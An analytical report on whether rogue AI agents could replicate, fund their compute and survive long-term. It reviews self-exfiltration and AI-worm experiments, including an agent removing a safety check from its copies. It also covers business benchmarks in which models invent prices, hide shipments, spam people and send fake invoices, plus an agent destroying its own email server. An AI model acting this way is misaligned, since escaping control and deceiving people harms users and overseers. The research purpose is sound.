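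The Claude models improved only at the stages after taking control of the target. Opus 4, released in May 2025, took full control in all 36 of its runs but moved the weights in only 8. Opus 4.5 moved the weights in 32 of 37 runs and started inference in 26, but 6 of its copies answered. Opus 4.6, released nine months after Opus 4, moved the weights in 35 of 36 runs, and 29 of its copies answered. GPT-5 took control in 45 of 47 runs and moved the weights in 20, but never started inference.

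Breaking in used up much of the open-weight models' context window, the limited amount of text a model can take in at once, so Air and colleagues told these agents to start a second agent to do the copying. This added a step that could fail. Qwen3.5-122B took control of the target in 30 runs, but the second agent started in only 15 of them.

Air and colleagues attribute most of the failures after this handoff to full context windows and slow transfers, which they say are not limits on what the models can do. This argument is only partly convincing. Better software might well fix both problems, but an agent outside a laboratory would also have to move very large files and keep track of a long job, so it makes sense to count these runs as failures for now.

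In a minority of successful runs, the agent worked out that the weights were public and downloaded them from Hugging Face onto the new machine instead of transferring them from its own, although nobody had suggested this. Opus 4.6 did this most often. An agent that runs on an open-weight model may therefore be able to skip the transfer, the stage at which many of these runs failed.

### Copies that make further copies

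Palisade tested the fifth stage in two ways. In the more controlled test, the researchers saved an exact snapshot of a machine on which Qwen3.5-122B had installed a working copy of itself, then used that copy to attack a new target. Among runs without a refusal, the first generation succeeded in 9 of 47, the second in 10 of 114 and the third in 6 of 94.

Multiplying these rates gives the chance that one attempt would run through all three generations without a second try at any of them:

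9/47 × 10/114 × 6/94 ≈ 0.001

That is about one in a thousand. Refusals would make an unassisted chain even rarer, because the third generation refused in 327 of its 421 runs. The researchers got this far by restarting from copies that worked. A chain outside a laboratory would not get this help, although several copies could each try several targets.

The other version was the unbroken chain of three copies from Canada to India, which took 2 hours 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes per copy. Every server on the route had a suitable GPU, and the researchers had set up each one so that the same address led to the next target. One successful chain shows that this can happen, but gives little idea of how often it would.

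### How outside experts saw it

Two experts interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* thought the mechanism was familiar. Jeff Watkins, chief AI officer at the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, described it as an agent carrying out fairly standard intrusion tasks. Antoine Casanova-Mazet, head of innovation at HIM Business School, called it "a worm with a planner attached", though he thought the speed of improvement was new. Watkins was more worried about criminals using agents to speed up ordinary attacks than about a model roaming the internet by itself.

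Watkins also doubted that a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos could currently replicate, because it needs so much hardware. Moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored company network would also probably look suspicious. Air and colleagues agree that such transfers leave signs, but point out that large model files and new inference servers are routine in organisations that work with AI. Those organisations also own the GPUs needed to run such models. The objection is therefore strongest for ordinary office networks, where an agent would seldom find a machine able to run it anyway.

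Air and colleagues think finding targets would probably be the main bottleneck outside the laboratory. An agent would need servers that have suitable GPUs, are reachable from the internet and are vulnerable to attack. Few servers have such GPUs, and Palisade did not test whether agents could find them. However, the researchers did not train any model to replicate, and they did not tune the harnesses to particular open-weight models. Either step might raise the success rates.

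### An AI worm

Guan and colleagues, who are mostly at the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, did build a harness for the purpose. They released a worm driven by an AI agent into a virtual company network that was cut off from the internet. The network's 33 machines included Linux servers, Windows machines and small devices such as a printer and a camera. The agent used an open-weight model from 2025 that fits on a single GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory.

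The researchers ran the experiment 15 times, for seven days each. On average, the worm correctly identified 31.3 weaknesses, took full control of 23.1 machines and installed a working copy of its harness on 20.4, or 62% of the network. In some runs it reached a seventh generation of copies. As in Palisade's experiments, the conditions were easy, because every machine had at least one planted weakness and none had antivirus or other active defences.

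Jack Clark, in the newsletter *Import AI 467*, gives a success rate for each stage of this study. The worm found the weakness about 80% of the time, exploited it about 53% of the time and then installed a copy 88% of the time. Each rate counts only attempts that got through the stage before, so the chance of getting through all three is their product:

0.80 × 0.53 × 0.88 ≈ 0.37

Every stage succeeds more than half the time, but the whole attempt fails nearly two times in three. Raising the weakest stage's success rate from 53% to 80% would bring the overall success rate up to 56%, while perfect copying would bring it to only 42%.

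The 53% is an average over machines, so easy machines count as much as hard ones. The worm made more attempts on the hard ones because it kept going back to them. Counting every attempt equally, Guan and colleagues put the success rate at 82% for finding the weakness and 44% for exploitation, which lowers the total to about 32%.

The worm reached 62% of the network despite these odds because different copies could try the same machine again. If every attempt had an independent 37% chance of success, at least one of two attempts would succeed 60% of the time, and at least one of five would succeed 90% of the time. But the chances varied widely between machines. The worm took control of one machine in all 15 attempts and of another in only 1 of 54. Retrying can make up for bad luck, but it helps much less when the model lacks the skill to take over a machine.

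About two thirds of the failures at the exploitation stage came from mistakes in the code the model wrote, though it had usually found the right weakness and chosen a suitable approach. A model that writes better code would probably do better here, and AI developers work hard to improve their models' coding.

Three of the machines had weaknesses that became public only after the model's training ended. Using published information about these weaknesses, the worm took full control in 41 of 67 attempts. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) judges the experiment stronger evidence that a worm can adapt than that it can avoid detection. That seems fair, because Guan and colleagues deliberately left out anything that would help the worm hide.

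The 88% figure for copying depended heavily on tools that Guan and colleagues wrote. The model kept making errors when it installed software on unfamiliar machines by itself, so the tools packaged the harness, installed what it needed and launched the new copy. The model stepped in when the tools failed. Several times, a new copy stopped at start-up because of a faulty safety check, and the parent agent found the check, removed it and tried again. Separate containment outside the agent's reach kept the worm inside the test network.

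A criminal could write similar tools once and give them to every copy. The difficulty that stopped most of Palisade's agents is therefore a smaller obstacle for a worm built by a skilled person than for an agent that starts with only general-purpose software.

The worm also had less to copy, because its copies in the main experiment did not include the model. Guan and colleagues call the worm self-sustaining because its design lets it run the model on GPUs it has taken over. In this experiment, however, they had 30 GPUs to share among 15 simultaneous runs, so they ran the model on those GPUs and had the copies send their requests there.

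They tested full copying separately, on the five machines meant to have GPUs, and gave the agent complete access from the start. It installed the model, started inference and launched a new copy in 22 of 32 attempts (69%). It launched a copy of some kind in 30 of the 32 (94%), including copies that relied on the shared GPUs. Copying the model was therefore quite difficult even when the agent had purpose-built tools and didn't need to break in.

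In the main experiment, the worm took control of those five machines in 56 of 108 attempts, or 52%. Multiplying the two success rates gives a rough estimate of 36% (0.52 × 0.69) for the whole process, from break-in to a copy with its own model, on machines with planted weaknesses and nobody defending them.

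## Paying for computing power

The agents in those experiments ran on machines that the researchers provided or that the agents broke into. A copy on a rented machine has to pay for every hour, and the hosting company will switch it off if the payments stop. It can stay online only if it earns enough to cover the rent or somebody keeps adding money to its account.

### The break-even calculation

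The inequality from Qu and colleagues in the first section compares revenue with costs over any period. For a copy that rents its own server, it is easier to work by the hour:

profit per hour = I × (1 − f) − S − R ÷ T

Here I is the copy's hourly income, f is the share of it that payment services take in fees, and S is the server's hourly rent. R is the cost of replacing a lost server or account, including prepaid rent and missed work, and T is the average number of hours between such losses. Setting the profit to zero gives the income the copy needs:

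I = (S + R ÷ T) ÷ (1 − f)

Take an open-weight model with 500 billion weights, whose file is about a terabyte. It fits on a server with eight Nvidia H200 GPUs, which have about 1.1 terabytes of memory between them. Rents vary a good deal between providers, so the figures here are round assumptions: $3 an hour per GPU, or $24 for the server, fees of 3%, and a lost server every 600 hours (25 days) at a cost of $600 each time. The copy then has to earn

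(24 + 600 ÷ 600) ÷ 0.97 ≈ $25.77 an hour,

which is about $619 a day or $226,000 a year.

A model with 27 billion weights can run on a single older GPU. If the GPU costs $1.50 an hour to rent and each loss costs $60, the break-even income is (1.50 + 60 ÷ 600) ÷ 0.97 ≈ $1.65 an hour, or about $40 a day. That is a sixteenth of what the large model needs, but the small model is worse at most things people would pay for.

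A server running the large model can answer many requests at once, so several agents can share its cost. If 20 agents shared one server, each would have to earn only $1.29 an hour. An agent can also buy inference from a company as needed. Qu and colleagues cite a running cost of roughly one dollar an hour for MiniMax-M2.5, a Chinese open-weight model. This is cheap, but the seller can refuse to serve the agent.

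Falling costs help an agent only while its customers keep paying the old price. Suppose the large model earns $30 an hour, which leaves a profit of $4.10. If its rent halves, the profit rises to $16.10. But its competitors' rents have halved too, and if they cut their prices until the same work pays $15 an hour, the profit drops to $1.55. A commenter in the 2024 debate predicted that profits from honest work would shrink in this way. A rogue copy would keep even less, because it has costs that a legal business doesn't, such as replacing the accounts it keeps losing.

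Freelance markets already show some of this pressure. Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of UCLA followed 49,610 freelancers on the platform Upwork from January 2021 to March 2026. According to SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026), they found that demand fell about 7% in the kinds of work most exposed to language models. Freelancers' hourly rates also became a better predictor of who got hired, while education, work history and ratings together became less predictive. 虎嗅网's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), a Chinese analysis, reports that Upwork's contracts for generative AI and creative production rose 90% in a year, but the average income per contract fell 13%.

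Some evidence is more favorable to sellers. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier* reports that OpenAI and Upwork found larger budgets and more hours in AI-related projects. But a client with a larger budget will probably also check more carefully who is doing the work.

### A shop in Anthropic's office

For *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic and Andon Labs, which tests AI agents by giving them businesses to run, put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small self-service shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, lost money by selling below cost and giving discounts (The Decoder, *Anthropic's Claude ran a store and lost money by selling below cost*). Staff talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss, and at one point it claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

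For the second phase, Anthropic switched to Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5, and gave the agent, Claudius, better software that showed what it had paid for each item and let it collect payment from customers before placing an order. A second agent, Seymour Cash, acted as its chief executive, and a third designed merchandise. The business grew to two machines in San Francisco and one each in New York and London, and loss-making weeks largely disappeared.

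Much of the improvement came from making Claudius follow procedures. It had to research the cost and delivery time of a new product before quoting a price, which raised its prices and made its promises more realistic. The chief executive was less useful. Discounts fell by about 80% after it arrived, but refunds tripled, and it approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it denied them. Anthropic points out that the chief executive ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots. In one message it reported revenue of $2,649.20 against a target of $15,000 and miscalculated the difference.

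Both agents remained easy to fool. They were ready to sign a contract fixing the January price of onions until an employee told them about a 1958 US law that bans onion futures. Claudius also tried to hire a security guard for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. When Anthropic let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* test a similar setup, the agent started with $1,000 and bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. Futurism reported that the test ended in financial ruin.

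People stocked this shop's shelves, delivered its goods and rescued the agents from bad deals. Claudius had no access to a payment interface, so a person had to make every purchase. Anthropic also supplied the premises and a building full of customers who liked the idea. The second phase is decent evidence that a model can price and sell goods to people acting in good faith, but an agent on its own would have had to find those people first.

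### A simulated year of business

Andon Labs also runs a simulation of the same kind of business, which lets it test many models under the same conditions. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) presented the first version partly as a test of the ability to acquire capital, which many hypothetical dangerous AI scenarios require. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3-mini made a profit in most runs. But every model had some runs that failed because it misread a delivery schedule, forgot an order or fell into a "meltdown" from which it rarely recovered. These failures showed no clear link to when the context window filled up, so a lack of memory doesn't seem to explain them.

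The current version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, is harder. An agent starts with $500 and has one simulated year to make as much money as it can. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and pays $2 a day for its location. The run ends early if the agent misses that fee for more than ten days in a row. Some suppliers try to cheat the agent, others go bankrupt, and customers demand refunds.

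By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra ranked first, with an average final balance of $15,515, and GPT-6 Sol ranked second, with $14,428, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). A simulated year cost $810 in model fees with Astra and $104 with Sol, so either model would have covered its own inference many times over if the profits had been real. Both balances were well below the roughly $63,000 that Andon Labs estimates a strong human strategy could reach, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*.

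Three of the models also ran machines at the same location, in competition with one another, and all of them ended up with less:

| Model | Balance when alone | Balance when competing | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | −27% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | −25% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | −12% |

That result involved only three sellers. It fits the earlier arithmetic about competition, but four games are too few to give the exact percentages much weight.

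The models made some of their money dishonestly. Opus 5.5 made up prices that it said other suppliers had charged, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had never paid for, and Grok 4.7 wrote in its notes that its policy was to hide duplicate shipments. Simulated suppliers may tolerate this longer than real ones would.

A stronger model can also do worse. Claude Fable 5.2 came twelfth in November 2026, according to a Chinese news report, 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). It recognised the test and recalled details from the paper about it. It suspected a trap when a supplier went bankrupt, and its orders were too small to get wholesale prices. Its score may therefore reflect how it behaves in a test more than how well it could run a business.

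### Real businesses with real money

The results have been much worse outside the simulation. In Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business*, an agent took over a working iPhone app with 61 users, along with a computer, an email address and $350. It was told to grow the business as much as possible. After 24 hours it had made sensible changes to the code and gained five users, but no new revenue. The experiment lost $447, of which $99.50 came out of the agent's balance.

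The company then gave seven leading models $300 each and told them to make as much money as possible, as it describes in Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026). In 72 hours they earned nothing. They spent about $2,800 on inference and $360 on other purchases. The inference bill works out at

$2,800 ÷ (7 × 72) ≈ $5.56 per agent per hour,

even though nearly all the agents slept for most of the time. One slept for more than 40 hours straight.

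The agents' main difficulty was finding customers. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 email addresses of job seekers and spammed them. Qwen 3.8 sent so much email that its providers blocked it, so it billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it hadn't done. Bottleneck Labs voided the invoices immediately. The agents had been told only to make money, and their behavior somewhat supports Qu and colleagues' warning that an agent seeking steady revenue could drift into illegal ways of getting it.

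The largest of these tests, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, ended in December 2026. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses of its own design. According to *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), each business got $1,000, a US bank account, a debit card, web hosting and a way to take card payments. The agents had no human help and were not allowed to contact strangers to make sales.

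All 15 businesses lost money. They made 12 sales, 11 of them by Claude's businesses, which included one that translated documents and one that sold funeral programmes. The average loss was $203 for Claude, $256 for Gemini and $89 for GPT. Astra sold nothing but came first because it spent so little.

Few people could start a business from nothing and turn a profit in 77 hours, and the ban on contacting strangers ruled out a common way of finding the first customers, so this result doesn't show that these models can't run a business. But a rogue copy would face the same slow start while paying for servers. At $619 a day, the large model in the example would use up $1,000 in about 39 hours.

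A longer trial has not gone well so far either. In September 2026, a visitor to Andon Labs' AI-run shop in San Francisco found it without customers and losing money fast, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

### Freelance work

An agent that sells its labour doesn't need stock or premises. The Remote Labor Index tests how much freelance work agents can do. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the test consists of 240 real projects in fields such as architecture, video animation and data analysis, which took professionals more than 6,000 hours in total. Human judges compare the agent's work with the paid professional's, and the agent succeeds if its work is at least as good.

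The best agent completed 2.5% of projects when the index came out. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8% less than eight months later. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and GPT-5.5 reached 6.3%.

These figures allow a rough break-even check. The projects were worth $144,000 in total, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, or $600 each. If clients paid the full price for acceptable work and nothing for the rest, an average attempt would bring in:

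- Fable 5: 0.158 × $600 ≈ $95, against a spending limit of $150
- Opus 4.8: 0.083 × $600 ≈ $50, against a limit of $50
- GPT-5.5: 0.063 × $600 ≈ $38, against a limit of $50

The agents didn't reach the limit on most projects, so their real costs were lower, and some of them may well have earned more than they spent. Qu and colleagues take this benchmark, as it stood in early 2026, to show that agents can cover their costs on a range of tasks, but they warn that it tests one isolated job at a time. In the real market, an agent would first have to win the job against people and other agents who can bid less than $600.

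An agent could do better by taking only the jobs it is good at, but it would have to know which ones those are. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge to replace the human ones, but it accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, while people accepted 6.25%. GPT-5.5 also used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was a crude, untextured shape. A freelancer who delivers such work soon gets bad ratings.

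However, the agents' success rate didn't fall on projects that took people longer, and a model may need only minutes to do a long digital art or coding job. An agent that found enough such jobs could earn what a person earns in a day while using very little computing power.

### Agents with their own wallets

Several public projects have tried to make an agent's income pay for its own computing. *79 days 2370 spent 50 earned*, by samiopenlife, is an agent's own account of one attempt. The agent had $30 a day for inference. It published articles and offered its services on marketplaces for AI agents, and in 79 days it earned $50, about 2% of the $2,370 it spent. One platform suspended its account without giving a reason, another marketplace rejected every bid it made, and a third never produced any jobs. All five of its sources of income had failed within 40 days, and it kept running only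 because somebody else paid the remaining $2,320.

Other projects have done better, at least for a while. Qu and colleagues cite a developer whose agent published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. That is about $1.19 an hour, which would pay for MiniMax-M2.5 but not for the small rented server in the example. The agent earned less than ten cents a post, and the income would end if the platform stopped accepting machine-written posts in such numbers.

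Truth Terminal, a chatbot with a social media account and a cryptocurrency wallet, became a "crypto millionaire", in the words of a BBC headline. The large model costs $226,000 a year to run, so a million dollars would keep it running for more than four years. But one windfall doesn't show that other agents could do the same, and if thousands of them issued their own novelty currencies, most of the currencies would probably find no buyers.

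Spending money has become easier for AI agents than earning it. Conway Research's Automaton can buy computing power and register its own web domains. In March 2026, the GPU rental company io.net announced a service that lets agents rent GPUs without human intervention, according to the press release *New io.net platform allows AI agents to purchase their own computing power* (2026). Some companies that sell inference also accept cryptocurrency. People usually still supply an agent's initial funds.

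### Identity checks and legal persons

Banks must check their customers' identities, and many cloud providers and freelance platforms do too. An AI agent has no passport or address, and it can't legally hold an account or sign a contract, so in practice a human or a company does this for it. Andon Labs supplied the bank accounts for its 15 businesses. It also signed the lease on a café in Stockholm before handing the café to an agent called Mona, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026).

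Cryptocurrency gets around part of this, because whoever has the cryptographic key controls the wallet. But it helps only with sellers who accept it, and most customers pay by card or bank transfer. Valentin's *The Agent Economy* describes two newer payment systems for agents: x402, for small payments directly between machines, and AP2, in which the agent pays under a mandate from a human. If systems like AP2 become standard, an agent without a person behind it will have fewer places to spend its money.

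Companies keep watching for fraud and automated behaviour after an agent opens an account. Qwen 3.8 lost its email this way, and in the formula the monitoring appears as a smaller T. An agent's own refusals can also get in the way. According to Faisal, GPT-6.2 Astra refused to accept websites' terms of service.

None of these checks is foolproof. A person might lend an agent an identity, knowingly or not, and Qu and colleagues note that agents can already hire people for physical tasks through an online marketplace. But a human helper wants to be paid, may talk to the police and could steal the agent's money.

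Qu and colleagues also discuss giving such agents a limited legal personality, so that the agents could be sued, fined and required to carry insurance. They worry that people would use this status to avoid liability, and would prefer rules that let authorities freeze an agent's funds while the people who enabled it stay responsible. Legal status could help an agent survive by letting it open a bank account, but a judge could then close the account.

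### Could governments cut off the supply?

Participants in the 2024 debate on LessWrong disagreed about whether these barriers could stop rogue agents. Richard Ngo thought it would be hard to stop agents from making money through crime but relatively easy to stop them from paying for computing power. He added that a population of agents would be easier to detect the more work it did.

Ryan Greenblatt doubted that governments could cut off the supply of computing power, because they would have to control who buys or rents ordinary servers with eight H100 GPUs, which companies all over the world offer. Hjalmar Wijk agreed. He said that anyone could buy or rent GPUs from many sellers with minimal identity checks, and that if the United States and its allies tightened the rules, GPUs would still be available as long as a few other countries did not follow. One commenter had rented three such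 servers the week before without any identity check.

That anecdote describes conditions in 2024, when nobody was trying very hard to keep AI agents from getting GPUs, so we can't infer from it what a determined government could do. Wijk himself expected GPUs to become harder for rogue agents to get over time, though not impossible.

The break-even formula suggests that controls could do a lot without being complete. Suppose they force the large model to rent from the few sellers who ask no questions, at twice the normal price, and that it now loses its server every 60 hours instead of every 600. It would have to earn

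(48 + 600 ÷ 60) ÷ 0.97 ≈ $59.79 an hour,

more than double the original $25.77. An agent living on honest freelance work would probably go under. One with a large criminal income, of the sort METR imagined, might just pay the higher price, and one that stole its computing power wouldn't pay rent at all. Ngo's confidence therefore seems best founded for agents that have to earn an honest living, and on the evidence so far those are struggling even without any new controls.

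## Staying in operation over months and years

An agent that keeps paying for its server can still get stuck, forget what it was doing or lose a password. Over longer periods, disks wear out and the model falls behind newer ones.

Much of the public evidence on long-running agents comes from the AI Village, a project of the research group AI Digest. Since April 2025 it has given AI models from several companies their own computers, internet access and a shared group chat. The agents get a new goal most weeks, such as organising an event. Binksmith's *How the AI Village works* describes the agents running for four hours every weekday, with staff typically sending one to four steering messages a week. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* later reports that the Village had grown to 27 agents working eight hours a day.

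One of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, logged 2,038 active hours over 419 days, or a little under five hours a day, according to AI Digest's *Gemini 2.5 Pro*. Staff set up the agents' accounts, fixed technical problems with the harness and, when Binksmith was writing, paid about $10,000 a month in running costs. The Village is therefore better evidence of how agents behave over a long period than of whether they could keep themselves running.

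### Getting stuck on a task

The shortest-lived faults are mistakes within a task, and an agent can fix most of them if it notices the mistake and tries something else. When something blocked Gemini 2.5 Pro, it would post hundreds of nearly identical messages saying that it would wait, according to a summary that AI Digest had Claude write. In one message it recognised that it was in a loop and added, "The only way out is to act, not talk. I will wait."

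AI Village's review of 2025 reports that two other agents, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, neglected their assigned goals for weeks at a time to work on spreadsheets. Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly wrote that it would make progress and then stopped 80 minutes early, so AI Village added an automatic nudge for idle agents. Anyone building an agent to run unattended could add a similar nudge with a few lines of ordinary software.

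An agent that wrongly believes it has finished is harder to guard against. *The Best Lack All Conviction*, an account of one day in the Village, describes Sonnet 4.5 setting out to answer a reader's comment on its blog, when the comment was actually on another agent's blog. Sonnet eventually announced that it had discovered its fourth "false completion".

Gorman (2026), who trains programmers, suspects in *The Secret To Long-Horizon Agent Autonomy?* that unnoticed errors explain many of the stories about coding agents that work alone for days. Gorman recommends checking the results with mutation testing, deliberately breaking a program to see whether its tests catch the fault. Gorman writes that this usually shows a high probability that the agents' code is broken without the owner realising it.

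Some long runs have produced software that works. Anthropic's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026) describes how 16 agents wrote a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run, without active human intervention. It can compile the Linux kernel, the core of a major operating system. But a compiler is unusually easy to check, because the agents can run it on existing programs and see immediately whether they have broken it. Some upkeep failures, such as a crashed server, are also obvious, but others, such as a backup that stopped saving files three months ago, may go unnoticed.

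Newer models get stuck less. AI Village's review found that GPT-5.2 had not repeated o3's habits of abandoning goals and inventing resources such as a phone or a budget. But human involvement still seems to affect results. The agents raised about $2,000 for charity in 2025, when viewers could talk to them, and $510 in a similar fundraiser in 2026, when viewers could not. AI Village's *More capable AI, less money raised* (2026) attributes the drop mainly to a smaller human audience and notes that the later agents did more impressive work.

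### Losing memory between sessions

An agent that runs for months fills its context window many times over, so it has to keep notes. After every 40 actions, the Village harness encourages an agent to write down what it wants to remember and start a fresh session. When the notes get too long, the agent rewrites them to be shorter.

The agents lose information this way. Binksmith writes that an agent will sometimes forget it has a Twitter account and never tweet again. The agents can search the Village's history, but they have to realise something is missing before they look for it. Kozobarich found that they wrote many lessons and guides but rarely went back to them, so they kept relearning the same lessons.

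Compressing an agent's memory can also distort what is left. Gemini 3.1 once made a note to avoid certain online discussions because the agents in them were repeating themselves. After it compressed its memory, the note became a warning about "context collapse within the simulation". Kozobarich explains that a summary tends to keep a conclusion and drop the doubts about it, so the agent later treats a guess as fact.

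Gemini 2.5 Pro had the most persistent false beliefs. In 2025 it spent two weeks convinced that it was trapped, when it was clicking in the wrong places, and staff had to fix its computer and persuade it otherwise. The next year it decided that a hostile intelligence was working against it through the computer. Staff asked the other agents to help, and the agents talked it out of this belief in nine minutes, according to AI Village's *Saving Gemini*. The correction was still in its memory a week later. Gemini went back to pursuing its goals but was no better at them, and it now blamed its misclicks on software bugs.

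An agent on its own would have had nobody to talk to. A second model that regularly checked the first one's notes might do the same job, and nine minutes of inference takes little compute, but the second model can be wrong too. On another occasion, Village agents spent a day looking for a document that didn't exist, and when people told them so, the agents thought they were being deceived.

### Repairing software that breaks

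Software eventually stops working if nobody maintains it, because the programs and services around it change. Holloran (2026), in *I Let Agents Run Eight Repos for Five Months*, describes handing much of this maintenance to agents. Five times a day, a small computer starts Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which fixes failed builds and handles updates to the outside software that the eight projects use. Holloran reviews the changes and decides which to accept. Five months of this is decent evidence that agents can do routine maintenance, but a person is still catching the bad repairs.

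Several benchmarks test whether agents can diagnose or repair faults in computer systems. The easiest to run, Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026), gives agents saved records, such as alerts and logs, from 59 incidents and asks only for a diagnosis. An agent that misses any of an incident's causes scores zero for that attempt, and one that finds them all loses marks for blaming anything else. If an incident has one cause, for example, naming it along with one false cause scores 50%.

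Claude Opus 4.7 led with 47% when the benchmark came out in May 2026. By late November, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 56.2%, according to Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark*. A model running from its own copy of the weights would probably be an open-weight one, and those models were not far behind in May. GLM-5.1 scored 40%, and Gemma 4, with only 31 billion weights, scored 37% at 14 cents per incident.

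*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can both diagnose and fix faults in live systems, using 90 problems. Stratus, an agent built for this kind of work, fixed 78.5% of them when running Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude Code with the same model diagnosed 72.6% correctly, and both diagnosed and fixed 60.7%. Adding unrelated minor glitches to the system lowered the latter figure to 53.7%, because agents tended to pursue the first anomaly they saw.

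The agents still fixed 22–62% of the problems they misdiagnosed, depending on the agent and conditions, often by trying a standard remedy for the symptom. They did worse on 13 problems of types that earlier benchmarks had left out, such as hardware faults and self-sustaining overloads. Claude Code's combined success rate fell from 61% on problems taken from older benchmarks to 28% on these. The size of the drop is uncertain with only 13 problems, and Claude Code did better on them with the extra glitches (49%) than without.

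The hardest of these tests is continuous. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) introduced about 60 faults into a running system over an hour and called on the agent every two minutes. On average, about six faults were active at once, and each disappeared after four to twelve minutes whether or not the agent had fixed it. An agent earned a third of the marks for connecting a fault to the alerts it caused, a third for locating the cause and a third for the repair.

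The best score was 41.3 out of 100, and nearly all of it came from finding faults rather than fixing them. The method that repaired the most faults in time, 2.4%, was a fixed set of rules with no language model, and it came second overall. Some agents left users with worse service than if nobody had done anything.

I would not read too much into the 2.4%.

Tian and colleagues tested Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, which were not the strongest models available. A rogue agent looking after one rented server would also rarely face a new fault every minute. In shorter runs with only five faults, one of the same agents handled 16.7% of them from start to finish, compared with none in the full test, although the shorter runs differed in other ways too. SREGym gave agents up to half an hour, so it is probably a better guide to ordinary upkeep.

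Neither test covers the risk that an agent disables itself, because the agents were repairing somebody else's system and their own model kept running whatever they did. An agent that breaks the server it runs on can't repair anything, as happened when one of the Fudan agents shut down its own model. An agent in that position needs ordinary restart software or another copy to bring it back.

### Accounts, hardware and ageing models

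Renewing a subscription is easy for an agent that remembers it and has the money. Getting back into a locked account is much harder, because the company may ask for a phone number or proof of identity. The Village provides little evidence about this, since people supply its agents with Google and GitHub accounts. Even so, the agents lost the final day of a project on global poverty to a two-space error in a file. They couldn't upload the correction because of login failures and trouble with the interface, according to a summary by Claude on AI Digest's timeline.

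An agent can also cut off its own access. Bau Lab (2026) ran six agents with email, persistent memory and unrestricted command lines for about two weeks in February 2026. One of them, Ash, destroyed its own email server to protect a secret. Many services send password resets by email, so an agent that depended on its own accounts to keep running might lose access to several of them if it did the same.

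Hardware fails more slowly, and an agent on a rented server can leave repairs to the hosting company. An agent on a machine that nobody maintains has to recognise the problem and move before the machine fails. In SREGym, Clark and colleagues made a disk return occasional errors when programs read from it. The agents blamed the application in every run, and none suggested checking the disk.

A model also grows outdated, because its weights contain nothing about events after its training. It can partly make up for this by reading, as the AI worm in the Toronto experiment did with newly published weaknesses. But reading doesn't make the model smarter, and the security systems and competitors it faces keep improving.

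The cheapest way to replace an old model is to download a newer open-weight one and give it the old model's notes and harness. The operation can then continue, but the new model may refuse the work or interpret the notes differently. The alternative is training, for which agents still rely on people. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that agents could do 79% of checks on training runs and 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). They failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference. These agents also had a leading company's computers to work with. A rogue agent could perhaps afford some fine-tuning, but training a competitive model from scratch would cost far more than keeping one server running.

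### What a 1% daily risk does over a year

Suppose an agent has a 1% chance each day of a fault it can't recover from. The chance that it is still running after a year is

0.99^365 ≈ 0.026,

or about 3%. Half of such agents would be gone within 69 days. For an even chance of lasting the year, an agent would need to get the daily risk down to about 0.19%.

Nobody has measured this risk for an agent with no human help, so the 1% is only an illustration. For a very rough comparison, Gemini 2.5 Pro was rescued from a false belief at least twice in 2,038 active hours in the Village. That is about 85 full days, so the rate was at least about 2.4% a day. It was an old model and might have recovered by itself, but 1% doesn't look absurdly high.

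Backup copies change the result a great deal, mostly because a surviving copy can replace a lost one. If there are two copies and the survivor always replaces the other within a day, both are lost only when they fail on the same day. The chance of that is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, so the pair's chance of lasting the year is 0.9999^365, or 96%. Without replacement, even ten copies do badly:

| Arrangement | Chance that a copy is running after a year |
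|---|---|
| One copy | 3% |
| Ten copies, never replaced | 23% |
| Two copies, replacement takes ten days | about 55% |
| Two copies, replacement within a day | 96% |
| The same, plus a 0.1% daily risk of a fault that stops both | 67% |

The copying experiments suggest that replacing a copy within a day would be hard for many models, particularly if they first had to find and pay for a new server.

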